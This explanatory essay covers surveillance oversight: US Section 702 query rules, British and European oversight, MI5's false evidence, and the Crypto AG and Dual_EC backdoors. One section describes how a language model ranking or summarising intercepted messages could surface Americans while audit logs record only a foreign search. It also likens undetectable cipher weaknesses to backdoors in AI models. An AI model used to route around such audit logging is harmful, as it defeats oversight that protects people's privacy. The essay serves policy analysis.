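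The government also argues that the searches are valuable. Information that the NSA obtained under Section 702 appeared in 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025. The privacy board's staff said that US person queries had helped to avert threats to life and to infrastructure, though the public can't verify most of this. Officials worry that the reform went too far, and that employees now skip useful searches because of the paperwork, the constant audits and the fear of punishment for an honest mistake. The Justice Department has heard that some employees may be reading through messages by hand instead of running a query. If so, the rules are slowing investigations and also causing some of the reading to go unlogged.

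Critics want the FBI to get a warrant before it reads an American's messages. In February 2025, a federal judge ruled in the case of a defendant named Hasbajrami that the Constitution generally requires one, but let the evidence stand because the agents had acted in good faith. The FISA Court has consistently held that no warrant is necessary. Klein (2026), a former chair of the privacy board, told senators that the intrusion is modest because the FBI receives the collection on only about 3% of targets. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, had argued that most such searches come too early in an investigation for agents to show probable cause. A warrant rule would have fixed the problem with the filter only if it covered reading an American's messages by any route, not just what the FBI's software treated as a query.

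### A secret ruling and a lapsed law

On 17 March 2026 the FISA Court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year. Its opinion is still classified, so the public knows about it only from unnamed officials and from senators. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) cites one person who said the judge had raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The Brennan Center for Justice, citing *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, says that the FBI had been using a second tool like the one it switched off, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), relaying a report in *WIRED*, says the court objected that analysts could retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons or records.

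If these accounts are accurate, the problem continued for more than a year after it was discovered. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect (2026) that it was unclear how analysts picked particular Americans from the lists the tools produced. The agencies may have had a legal argument that these tools differed from the first one.

The privacy board could not settle the matter. President Trump had dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving only Beth Williams and no quorum. The board's staff wrote its report on Section 702, dated 2 April 2026, and no quorate board voted on it. The staff had access to classified material and found the programme valuable and the reforms promising. But they assessed the procedures the court had approved in 2025, so their public report does not address the concerns in the March 2026 ruling.

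Congress had given some of its leaders the right to attend the FISA Court's hearings. The Justice Department's rules barred them from taking notes and from attending parts of the proceedings. The two senior members of the Senate Judiciary Committee complained about this in November 2025.

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. The Senate rejected a three-year renewal, Congress passed a short extension, and the law lapsed on 12 June, for the first time since 2008. Surveillance continued under existing orders. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that these orders remain valid until their own expiry dates, which for the March 2026 order is in March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

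The programme now rests on a ruling that the public cannot read. In April, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, a Republican and a Democrat, asked for its release within 15 days. The law gives the government 180 days to publish an opinion after the court issues it. The government published the 2025 opinion after 178 days, but the deadline for the 2026 opinion passed on 13 September. In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff called the delay illegal and asked for the names of the officials responsible.

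The privacy group EPIC requested the opinion under freedom-of-information law on 7 October. The intelligence director's office agreed to expedite the request but did not reply to two emails about its progress, according to the complaint described in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026). EPIC sued on 24 November. The opinion was still secret at the end of that month, while Congress was considering whether to bring the law back. EPIC could at least request the opinion by its date, because people had told reporters that it existed.

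### When a language model does the searching

With the participants filter, an analyst had to choose a name from a list. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could make that choice instead. Suppose the analyst with 3,000 messages asks a model to summarise them and rank the suspect's contacts by how likely they are to help him. The model puts a woman in Ohio at the top and describes what she wrote. The analyst now knows roughly what a US person query would have told him, but he never typed her name or picked it from a list. If the system logs only search terms, it will record one search for a foreigner.

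Models can also change how the first search works. A conventional search engine looks for matching words, while one built on a language model converts the analyst's question and each message into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the messages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A question about people sending money to fighters could bring up an American's message that contains none of those words. Because the question doesn't identify her, a rule that depends on spotting Americans' names and addresses would not apply until after the analyst had read her message.

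In 2023 the FISA Court let the NSA treat some automated work as "processing", which does not count as a query. Under this exemption, a machine may label, sort and organise raw messages so long as it neither shows them to a person nor puts them to use. The court reasoned that information that stays unread in a computer does little harm to privacy. It approved a CIA system on similar grounds in 2024. The court also recognised that a machine could harm someone without a human reading anything, for instance by adding an American to a no-fly list. The descriptions of both agencies' tools are heavily redacted, and the *Texas Law Review* article only infers that they use language models.

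A summary on an analyst's screen would fall outside the exemption, because it presents information to a person. It is less certain whether the summary would count as a new query if an earlier search had already retrieved the messages. The Justice Department's decision on the participants filter, a drop-down menu, suggests that it should, but the department took about ten years to consider whether using that filter counted as a query.

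*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues that the law in effect keeps a human in charge, because every query needs a factual reason before anyone looks, and a model could hardly supply one without first reading the messages. This is right about a model that starts its own searches. But the requirement does less to restrain an analyst who gives a good reason for searching for a foreigner and then lets the model decide which Americans to tell him about.

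Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using language models erodes the rules that protect Americans. In *Why bother querying FISA databases when you can prompt instead*, the campaign group Restore the Fourth wants legislation to cover every time a model takes in an American's messages. Counting each of these times as a query would probably produce a huge and useless total, since a model may read every message merely to build an index. It would be more useful to log the analyst's instructions, the messages the model drew on and each American it described to the analyst. An auditor could then ask whether there was a good reason to single out any of those Americans. The FBI may struggle to build such a log soon, because intelligence officials concluded in May 2025 that it lacked the resources to set up near-real-time monitoring of its existing searches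 within a year.

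## Courts and inspectors for secret surveillance in Britain and Europe

The plaintiffs in *Clapper* lost because they could not show that anyone had intercepted their messages. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg had not required such proof in *Klass v. Germany* (1978), in which five lawyers challenged a German law that let the authorities open letters and tap telephones in secret. None of the lawyers could say that he had been watched. The judges heard the case anyway, because otherwise a state could take away people's right to privacy by keeping its surveillance secret. They added that the threat of surveillance makes people communicate less freely, so the law affected everyone in Germany who used the post or a telephone. The lawyers still lost, because the judges found the German safeguards good enough.

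Some later decisions let people challenge a surveillance law because it might apply to them, while others required a "reasonable likelihood" that the security services held information on the applicant. The court resolved this conflict in *Case of Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Zakharov ran a publishing company and the St Petersburg branch of a group that monitored press freedom. Russia made mobile phone companies install equipment that gave the security services direct access to every customer's calls. Zakharov had no proof that they had listened to his calls, and the government said they had not.

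The judges in Strasbourg now consider whether the law could reach the applicant, either because it targets a group he belongs to or because it covers every user. They also consider whether his country offers an effective remedy to someone who merely suspects surveillance. If it does, he must show that something about his own situation puts him potentially at risk; otherwise, he need not show any particular risk.

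Zakharov won. Russian rules forbade the phone companies' equipment from logging interceptions, and the judges concluded that no supervisor could therefore discover an illegal one. The FBI's participants filter had the same defect, apparently by accident. Russian prosecutors had only fire-alarm oversight of the security service's counterintelligence taps, meaning they could inspect them only after an individual complained. The state never told people that it had tapped them, so hardly anyone was able to complain.

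### Telling people afterwards

People could complain in the ordinary way if the state told them once it had stopped watching them. The court has never required this in every case, because a threat may last for decades after the surveillance ends, and a notice can reveal an agency's methods or even its agents. But it says the state should tell the person as soon as it can do so without defeating the purpose of the surveillance. In Germany an independent commission decided when that moment had come, and the court approved. Bulgaria, which had no duty to notify anyone at any point, lost its case. Britain had no such duty either, but it won a case in 2010 because anyone who suspected surveillance could go to a special tribunal without having been notified.

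In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the judges said that a tribunal open to people who haven't been notified of surveillance might protect them better than notification would. Governments can use national security exceptions to avoid sending notices, and an agency that collects foreigners' messages in bulk may not know where those people are. Without notification, the body hearing complaints must be independent of the government, let both sides argue as far as possible, and give reasons for its decisions. It must also be able to order an agency to stop intercepting messages and destroy those it holds.

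That reasoning is sound for people who suspect surveillance. But someone an agency watched for no good reason will never apply to a tribunal if they noticed nothing. Notification would reach at least some of those people.

### End-to-end safeguards

Campaigners and journalists brought the *Big Brother Watch* case after Snowden's documents described bulk interception by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ copied traffic from chosen internet cables and filtered it by computer using "selectors", such as a person's email address. Analysts could then read some of what remained. The European Court of Human Rights thought the intrusion on privacy grew at each stage, so a single check at the start was not enough.

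It therefore asked for "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must approve the operation at the outset, knowing its purpose and which cables the agency is likely to tap. The application must at least name the categories of selectors. Before using a selector tied to an identifiable person, the agency must record why doing so is necessary and proportionate and get separate internal approval. It must keep detailed records at every stage, from the choice of cables to deletion, and an independent supervisor must be able to check them. Another independent review must be available afterwards.

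Britain failed on three of these points. A minister, not an independent body, had approved the warrants, the applications had left out the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to individuals had not needed prior approval. The court found a violation of the right to privacy but praised the inspectors and the tribunal. It noted that in 2016 the inspectors had examined 970 warrants, equal to 61% of the number in force at the end of the year.

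### How the British system works

By the time of the judgment, Britain had replaced the law it concerned with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. For the most intrusive powers, a minister first decides whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, then reviews the decision. The warrant needs both approvals, though in urgent cases the judge's comes after the warrant is issued.

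The judges seldom refuse applications. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), they turned down 13 that year, including one of 3,059 for targeted interception and eight of 3,036 for interfering with phones, computers and other equipment. They approved all 27 warrants for bulk interception. The low refusal rate could mean that the judges defer to ministers or that the agencies send them only sound applications. The judges also asked for more information in 93 cases, and some applicants revised their requests before getting approval.

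IPCO, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, also inspects the people who use the powers. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge, has been commissioner since 2019. His staff carried out 393 inspections in 2024, 36 of them at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. According to the Strasbourg court, inspectors pick a sample of warrants, read the reasons that analysts gave for their selectors, and question the staff. They can also demand documents. In July 2024 the foreign secretary became the first official to withhold any, saying that the papers were outside the commissioner's remit. Leveson disagreed and made a formal demand, and a new foreign secretary handed over the papers that September.

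Inspections do find problems. At IPCO's request, MI5 (the domestic security service) and GCHQ checked their laptops, tablets and memory sticks in 2023, and each found that a "considerable number" of devices that might hold secret material were missing. Most of these had encryption or a PIN. The same year, inspectors found that MI5 had arranged for companies to voluntarily hand over communications data, such as records of who contacted whom and when. GCHQ also interpreted the rules as allowing this. Leveson ruled that both had failed to take proper account of an official code of practice, although he accepted that following it strictly would be unworkable. The government then removed the relevant paragraph from the code.

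Inspectors depend on records here too, but one of the intelligence agencies' newer powers may leave few records to inspect. Since 2025, the agencies have needed a warrant to examine large datasets that stay on somebody else's computers. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) warned that auditing this access might often be technically impossible, or unwise for security reasons, since an agency would not want to leave a trail showing whom it was looking for.

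### Errors, and who hears about them

Agencies report most errors themselves. MI5, GCHQ and MI6 (the foreign intelligence service) reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 the year before. MI5 made 203 of the 333. More than half of MI5's errors involved bulk personal datasets, large collections of records mostly about people of no interest to the agency. IPCO attributes most of the increase to MI5 checking its staff's searches more closely and finding typing mistakes.

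Leveson must tell a person about an error if it caused them significant prejudice or harm and telling them is in the public interest. In 2024 he found no error that serious. IPCO investigated nine possible cases, in which police trying to help someone in danger went to the wrong address because of an administrative mistake. The previous year it investigated 11 and found two that qualified, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report*. One concerned the seizure of migrants' phones and the other a wrongful arrest.

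Those victims had every reason to know something had happened to them, even if they did not know why. The test works less well for errors that victims can't notice. If an analyst reads the wrong person's messages and does nothing with them, the commissioner may well decide that the harm was not significant, and that person will never hear of the error. McNamara (2019), in *Serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers*, complained that the commissioner's first annual report left it unclear how often people learned of serious mistakes. Later, clearer figures show that hardly anyone learns of them.

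Anyone who suspects surveillance can apply, without proof, to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a panel of judges and senior lawyers. The tribunal can require the agencies to produce secret files, hear evidence without the applicant present, and ask its own counsel to argue on the applicant's behalf. It can cancel warrants, order the destruction of records and award compensation. If it finds nothing unlawful, it tells the applicant only that it has made no determination in their favour, whether MI5 watched them lawfully or never watched them.

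### The data MI5 could not account for

MI5 kept some of the material it had intercepted in computer systems where it could not be sure who had copied what, or whether anyone had deleted data when the law required. Staff had raised concerns about this for years before MI5 told the commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, in February 2019. He called the way MI5 had held the data "undoubtedly unlawful". The public learned the details that June through a lawsuit by Liberty, a civil rights group.

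Liberty and another group, Privacy International, then took MI5 to the tribunal. In January 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019. It also found that, for part of that time, home secretaries had kept approving warrants without adequate enquiries. But it refused to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data, because it judged that doing so would damage national security.

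Inspectors visited MI5 throughout those years but did not find this problem. In 2016 they visited every interception agency, and their inspections covered the storage and destruction of intercepted material. The Strasbourg court was mainly judging GCHQ's bulk interception, but it relied on that year's inspections when it called the supervision "independent and effective", although the inspectors had missed a serious breach at MI5.

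### False evidence about Agent X

In 2022 the government went to court to stop the BBC from identifying an MI5 informant known as Agent X, a neo-Nazi whose former partner accused him of attacking her. MI5 gave evidence that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents are, but one of its officers had departed from the policy while talking to a BBC journalist. MI5 relied on the same false account in the tribunal, where the woman had brought a claim.

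IPCO's inspectors came close to exposing this when they examined MI5's handling of the agent in 2022 and found significant failings. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* describes an early draft of their report that contradicted MI5's evidence to the court. MI5 then gave the inspectors false information, and they rewrote the draft. IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office* confirms that the original draft was correct.

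The BBC revealed MI5's false evidence in 2025. Its reporter could contradict MI5 from his own knowledge because he had taken part in the conversation with the officer. No outsider could have done so if the officer had spoken only to colleagues.

Two official inquiries followed, one inside MI5 and one commissioned by the home secretary, and both cleared MI5 of deliberate wrongdoing. The High Court rejected them in July 2025, according to the BBC's *MI5 false evidence was a serious failing, Cooper says*. The BBC's *How MI5 piled falsehood on falsehood in the case of neo-Nazi spy*, the reporter's own account, describes how MI5 gave the judges unfair summaries of the inquiries and resisted handing over the originals. Starmer (2025), in *Provision of False Evidence by MI5*, told Parliament that the High Court had found that it was deceived, along with the tribunal, the commissioner and the special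 advocates (lawyers with security clearance).

Prime Minister Starmer then ordered an investigation, led by Leveson's deputy, Sir John Goldring. This put IPCO in charge of a case in which MI5 had misled IPCO's own inspectors, though the High Court had recommended the arrangement. Goldring's team had to look well beyond the evidence the courts had seen. IPCO's *Agent X Progress update* (2025) mentions "a great many documents" that MI5 had not given the courts.

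IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises Goldring's findings. The officer knew all along what he had done and did not report it. Others at MI5 also knew, and the agent's file contained evidence that should have prompted questions. MI5 twice wrongly assured IPCO that it had followed the policy. Goldring called the failures "serious and systemic". *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (Lawless, 2026) reports that MI5 had by then apologised to the woman and paid her compensation, and that the home secretary promised stronger oversight.

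The inspectors in this case had access and reached the right conclusion, but they gave it up because they accepted the word of the agency they were inspecting. IPCO's annual report for 2024, which Leveson submitted three weeks after the High Court's ruling, still praised the agencies' "strong culture" of reporting their own errors. Officers may report accidental errors such as typing mistakes, but one who has broken a rule on purpose has much less reason to report himself.

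### What inspectors say about AI

IPCO's inspectors have begun asking about artificial intelligence. They use a written definition of the systems that concern them, which covers ordinary office software with AI features. They want to know about any AI that helps staff apply for warrants, carry out surveillance, analyse the results, or decide what to keep and delete. The main worries, according to IPCO's *Policy Documents*, are how many more people an agency could investigate with AI and how the intrusion on each person's privacy might change.

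Leveson has disagreed with the government about training data. The agencies may keep some bulk datasets under lighter rules if the people in them have little or no expectation of privacy. A draft code suggested that using a dataset to build and test machine learning models could help show that this expectation is low. Leveson replied that, depending on what a model is for, such a use "might actually suggest the contrary".

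The annual report contains no findings about how the agencies use AI, and its chapter on technology describes no system at any of them. IPCO has an advisory panel of technical experts, but its 2025/26 budget of £15.31 million was about 4% smaller than the year before. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. If AI lets an agency examine many more people with the same staff, inspectors who read a fixed number of files will see a smaller share of its work.

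### The argument over bulk collection

Some critics think this oversight makes matters worse by giving bulk collection a respectable legal basis. Verfassungsblog (2021), a site for constitutional lawyers, argued that the real significance of *Big Brother Watch* was its endorsement of mass surveillance. Britain lost the case, but only one of the 17 judges, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, rejected bulk interception itself. In his separate opinion, he accused the court of giving in to a "fait accompli" and objected that "usefulness is not the same thing as necessity and proportionality".

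The majority replied that bulk interception is vital for finding threats that a state does not yet know about. They relied partly on Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, who had studied secret evidence and concluded that no alternative, or combination of alternatives, could replace bulk interception. Leveson also says that overseers abroad cite the British system as a benchmark.

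The critics are right that the safeguards mostly regulate how GCHQ collects messages in bulk, not whether it should. The case for bulk collection also rests on secret evidence that the public can't test. But a ban would still require inspectors, because only someone with access to GCHQ's systems could tell whether the collection had stopped.

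## Crypto AG and the secret reading of other governments' messages

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company and had it weaken many of its machines so that their codebreakers could read the messages. The victims were governments rather than ordinary telephone users. Many had codebreakers of their own, but most never worked out what was happening.

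### How to rig a cipher machine

A simple electronic cipher machine turns each letter into a number and adds to it a number from a long, random-looking stream. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, produces the same stream and subtracts it to recover the letter. An eavesdropper without the stream sees only text that looks random.

The stream can't be truly random, because two machines have to produce it independently, and sooner or later it repeats. In a good machine that takes far longer than anyone will use it. Suppose a rigged machine repeats early, so that two messages, *m*₁ and *m*₂, use the same stretch of stream, *k*. An eavesdropper can subtract one scrambled message from the other:

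(*m*₁ + *k*) − (*m*₂ + *k*) = *m*₁ − *m*₂

The stream has cancelled out, leaving a blend of two ordinary messages. A codebreaker can separate them by guessing a likely word in one, such as "ambassador", and checking whether the guess produces sensible text in the other.

The machine's owner notices nothing, because messages still arrive intact and the scrambled text still looks random. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) describes how Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, saw in the mid-1960s that a clever mathematician could design circuits that repeated in this way. In 1967 Crypto began selling its first all-electronic machine, whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The agency still had to intercept the messages, but the rigged designs could reduce months of codebreaking to seconds.

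Crypto always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a weak one for the rest. According to the BND's internal history, the weaknesses had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if anyone found them, "easily masked as implementation or human errors". Buyers therefore learned very little when a product passed the usual tests, and the same problem arises with back doors in AI models.

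### A company with two secret owners

Crypto's founder, Boris Hagelin, had worked with American intelligence since 1951, when he agreed over dinner to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. By the late 1960s he was nearly 80, and the CIA worried about who would own the company next. The CIA and the BND became partners in an agreement that DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) places in Munich in 1970. They bought Hagelin out for about $5.75 million, and a Liechtenstein law firm hid their names. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

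More than 120 countries used Crypto's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s. The documents that Miller read identify at least 62 customers, including Iran, India, Pakistan, Argentina and the Vatican. The Soviet Union and China suspected that the company had Western ties and never bought from it. At times in the 1980s, messages sent using Crypto machines made up roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

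The Germans came to fear exposure and sold their share to the CIA for $17 million in 1993. The CIA kept the company running, subsidising it as it lost its market to encryption software, and sold off the assets in 2018. *The Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation in February 2020, after obtaining a 96-page CIA history and a parallel German one from a source they did not name.

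### Suspicions that came to nothing

Crypto's engineers came close to discovering the secret several times. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. An engineer named Peter Frutiger had apparently repaired the Syrians' machines without permission, and Crypto's chief executive fired him. The CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep Frutiger employed so that he would stay quiet.

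The next year the company hired Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials thought "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, concluded that they could break one machine by comparing just 100 characters of scrambled text with the original. Caflisch later designed a cipher so strong that the NSA feared it could not read it. The company had built 50 machines with the cipher before executives noticed, and they sold those machines to banks. The chief executive eventually told some researchers that Crypto "was not entirely free to do what it wanted", which they took to mean that the German government imposed limits. To prevent further trouble, the CIA and BND recruited a Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, whose reputation discouraged colleagues from challenging the designs.

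*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), an inquiry report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, describes how Crypto's former head of research approached the Swiss police through army contacts in 1977. He told them, correctly, that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken the machines it sold abroad. The police asked the army's signals specialists for help, but the specialists needed a machine that Crypto had sold to a foreign government and did not get one until 1982. A year later they reported that they could neither prove tampering nor rule it out, although the circuits did not match the manual. The police had already shelved the idea of a criminal investigation in 1980.

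Customers had suspicions too. After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina believed that its Crypto equipment had exposed its messages. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and said that the NSA had probably cracked an old speech scrambler, but that Argentina's main Crypto machine was "unbreakable". Argentina kept buying Crypto equipment. In 1986 President Reagan publicly described messages about a disco bombing that Libya's embassy in East Berlin had sent to Tripoli. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines and began to worry about its own.

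Six years later Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who did not know the machines were rigged. He spent nine months in custody, until Crypto paid $1 million that the BND had secretly provided. Back in Switzerland, he told reporters about his suspicions, and in 1994 he appeared on Swiss television alongside a disguised Frutiger. Crypto's new chief executive went on television to deny the allegations, which he knew were true. The CIA's historians thought his performance might have saved the operation.

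The Swiss police questioned Bühler again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could describe any alleged tampering. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital, and closed the case in May 1995. That December *The Baltimore Sun* reported that NSA officials had visited Crypto in the 1970s posing as consultants. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts during these years, but Iran resumed buying almost at once.

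None of these people knew everything. The engineers could show that a design was weak but not who had ordered it, and the police could see that someone was hiding the company's ownership but not who. The manufacturer lied to worried customers who asked.

Foreign intelligence services knew that Crypto AG's ciphers had been weakened, but they had good reason to stay quiet. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a blog post with a translation of the inquiry's summary, mentions an alliance of Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France that shared the details of the weakened ciphers. Rivals often expose wrongdoing because they gain from doing so, but a rival who discovered this weakness gained more by using it.

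### What Swiss intelligence knew

GPDel found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service also had reliable information, from autumn 1993, that American and German intelligence owned Crypto and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. The service set out to break that encryption itself and collected technical details of the ciphers. From the early 2000s it had dependable access to those details, with American consent.

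While the federal police were investigating Bühler's claims, the service falsely told them that it had no indication that foreign intelligence agencies were behind Crypto. The police spent months looking for an answer that another part of the government already had. A March 1994 briefing note also concealed the truth from the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger.

Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew at any time. The secret barely survived a reorganisation in 2010. The first director of the new intelligence service learned that year that Crypto had sold weak machines. In 2017 staff explained to him how Switzerland could exploit them and what he might do about it, but he refused a written note. His successor learned much the same in 2019, asked for a full review, and told the defence minister, Viola Amherd, that August. By then the service had heard that journalists were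 investigating. The cabinet learned about Crypto in November.

GPDel found no evidence that the intelligence services had told any earlier defence minister. It remains unclear whether Villiger knew who owned Crypto. According to the CIA history, a member of parliament who sat on the company's board told Villiger who the owners were. Villiger thought he had probably spoken to this man about Crypto, but did not remember hearing about the owners. The board member denied having known who they were.

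GPDel, the oversight body, did no better than the ministers. In 1994 the police told it that they had found no concrete evidence of a crime, and it apparently asked nothing more. In 2007 it received a fact sheet explaining that many makers of cipher machines built weaknesses into the machines they sold to certain customers, at the request of the United States and some of its allies, and that countries such as Switzerland could benefit. Nobody mentioned that one of the manufacturers was Swiss. GPDel held another hearing on encryption in 2009, which concentrated on whether Switzerland's own equipment was safe.

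The inquiry could reconstruct all this largely because the old files survived in a converted army bunker. GPDel called that a stroke of luck, since Swiss intelligence had spent years destroying other records, some of them unlawfully.

GPDel concluded that the cooperation with the Americans was legal but made Switzerland jointly responsible for what Crypto did, and that ministers should have known about it. It recommended that the defence ministry inform the cabinet whenever intelligence cooperation with a foreign service involves a Swiss company. It also wanted the government to buy encryption only from domestic suppliers whose work it could check. Crypto had apparently never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, but another Swiss firm had. SRF identified that firm as Omnisec.

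### The arguments for and against the operation

Learning what foreign governments are planning is the ordinary work of an intelligence service, and the Crypto operation did it very well. While Iran held American hostages in 1979 and 1980, the NSA could answer about 85% of President Carter's questions about how Tehran was reacting to messages, according to Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the agency. Asked if he had qualms about the operation, Inman said, "Zero". The Swiss benefited too, and Swissinfo reports that Philippe Bauer, a member of the inquiry, called the access a service to the country, especially when Libya was holding Swiss hostages. The operation also mainly targeted governments, whereas the NSA's bulk collection of phone records included millions of private citizens.

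But the targets included NATO allies. The Americans wanted to read the messages of Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, which shocked the Germans. Crypto bribed officials and smeared competitors to win contracts. It also sent employees abroad to sell rigged machines without telling them of the risk, and Bühler spent nine months in an Iranian jail as a result.

Critics of the operation also ask what the United States did with its knowledge of atrocities. Military governments in South America used Crypto machines, and American spies monitored their assassination campaigns. Kornbluh (2020), writing for the National Security Archive, a research centre that campaigns for declassification, asks whether officials had a duty to expose or stop such abuses. The internal histories largely leave the subject out. Agencies always had a reason to keep quiet, because acting on one decoded message risked revealing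 that they could read the rest.

Swiss scholars disagree about whether Switzerland violated its neutrality. The lawyer Oliver Diggelmann told Swissinfo that it clearly had, by acting as a "sidekick" for American spying. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel thought the question mattered only if the authorities knew. GPDel's findings make it hard to say whether they did, because a few intelligence officials knew and their ministers apparently did not.

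The case for reading Iran's messages during the hostage crisis seems strong to most people who accept espionage at all, but it is a much weaker defence of how Switzerland was governed. The operation had to be kept secret from its targets to work, but probably not from a Swiss defence minister. Telling a minister would have added some risk of a leak, but somebody answerable to parliament could then have weighed the intelligence against the danger to Crypto's staff and to Switzerland's reputation.

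### Dual_EC, a suspect cipher that anyone could read

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers. The NSA had promoted one of them, Dual_EC. It was far slower than the other three, and it depended on two fixed constants, *P* and *Q*, whose origin the standard did not explain.

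*P* and *Q* are points on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which mathematicians can add points together and multiply them by whole numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*. It uses *s* × *Q* to produce its output and *s* × *P* to produce its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the constants picked a number *d* and set *P* = *d* × *Q*. That person can take the point behind an output and multiply it by *d*:

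*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

This gives the generator's next secret number, from which an attacker can calculate every later output. The generator trims each output slightly, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities to recover the point, which a computer can do quickly. The numbers look random to everyone else, and nobody had a practical way to calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*.

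Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, demonstrated this at a conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of planting a back door, because they could not tell whether anyone knew *d*. The security writer Bruce Schneier advised people to avoid the generator, but NIST kept it in the standard. RSA Security, an encryption company, continued to use it as the default in one of its products. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

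In September 2013, *The New York Times* reported that memos leaked by Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC. It proposed removing the algorithm in April 2014 and published a standard without it in June 2015. Dual_EC had been a standard for nine years, almost eight of them after the public warning in 2007.

Outsiders found the possible back door in Dual_EC in little more than a year because NIST had published the whole design. Crypto's customers had machines whose designs came from the company that was deceiving them, and the full story took half a century to emerge. But even with the published design, Shumow and Ferguson could prove only that a back door was possible, not that anyone had built one, and NIST acted only after a leak about the NSA's intentions. Even in 2026, when AI systems began finding weaknesses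 in older encryption, it was impossible to tell from the mathematics of a flaw whether someone had put it there on purpose.

The 2007 warning was still useful because a cautious engineer could switch to one of the other three generators without having to prove anything about the NSA. Argentina, by contrast, had to decide whether to trust a visiting expert who was working for the people reading its messages.

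Those who kept using Dual_EC also ran a risk that didn't depend on the NSA's intentions. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual_EC with its own version of the constant *Q*, which an intruder had replaced in 2012. Researchers who studied the change concluded that it would have let whoever chose the new constant decrypt customers' private traffic.

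## AI-found weaknesses in encryption, 2026

In 2026 researchers at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption that much of the internet uses. Nobody had to plant these weaknesses, whereas the possible back door in Dual_EC depended on constants that somebody had chosen.

Harm from decryption is among the hardest to detect. Suppose a foreign spy agency copies a patient's encrypted emails to her doctor in 2026 and stores them until it works out how to read them in 2034. Nothing happens to her phone or the doctor's computer in either year, and the only record that the emails were read is on the agency's own machines. If that country later refuses her a visa because of something in the emails, she will not know the reason.

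### Why old messages are at risk

With Crypto AG's machines, the sender and the recipient needed the same secret key. A shopper and an online bookshop that have never dealt with each other share no secret, so they rely on public-key encryption. In the simplest form of this method, the bookshop has two keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key will unscramble it. The keys are mathematically related, so the method is secure only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

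RSA, a method named after its three inventors, relies on the difficulty of reversing a multiplication. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two factors of 3,233 is harder. The number in a 1,024-bit RSA key has about 309 digits, and the number in a 2,048-bit key, a common size today, has about 617. The other main method uses elliptic curves, as Dual_EC did. Both methods can also produce digital signatures, which show that a software update came from its maker.

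A large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates using the quantum states of particles, could break both methods, but nobody has built one that large. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on different mathematical problems, which should also resist quantum computers. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards on 13 August 2024, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Several of the new methods use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

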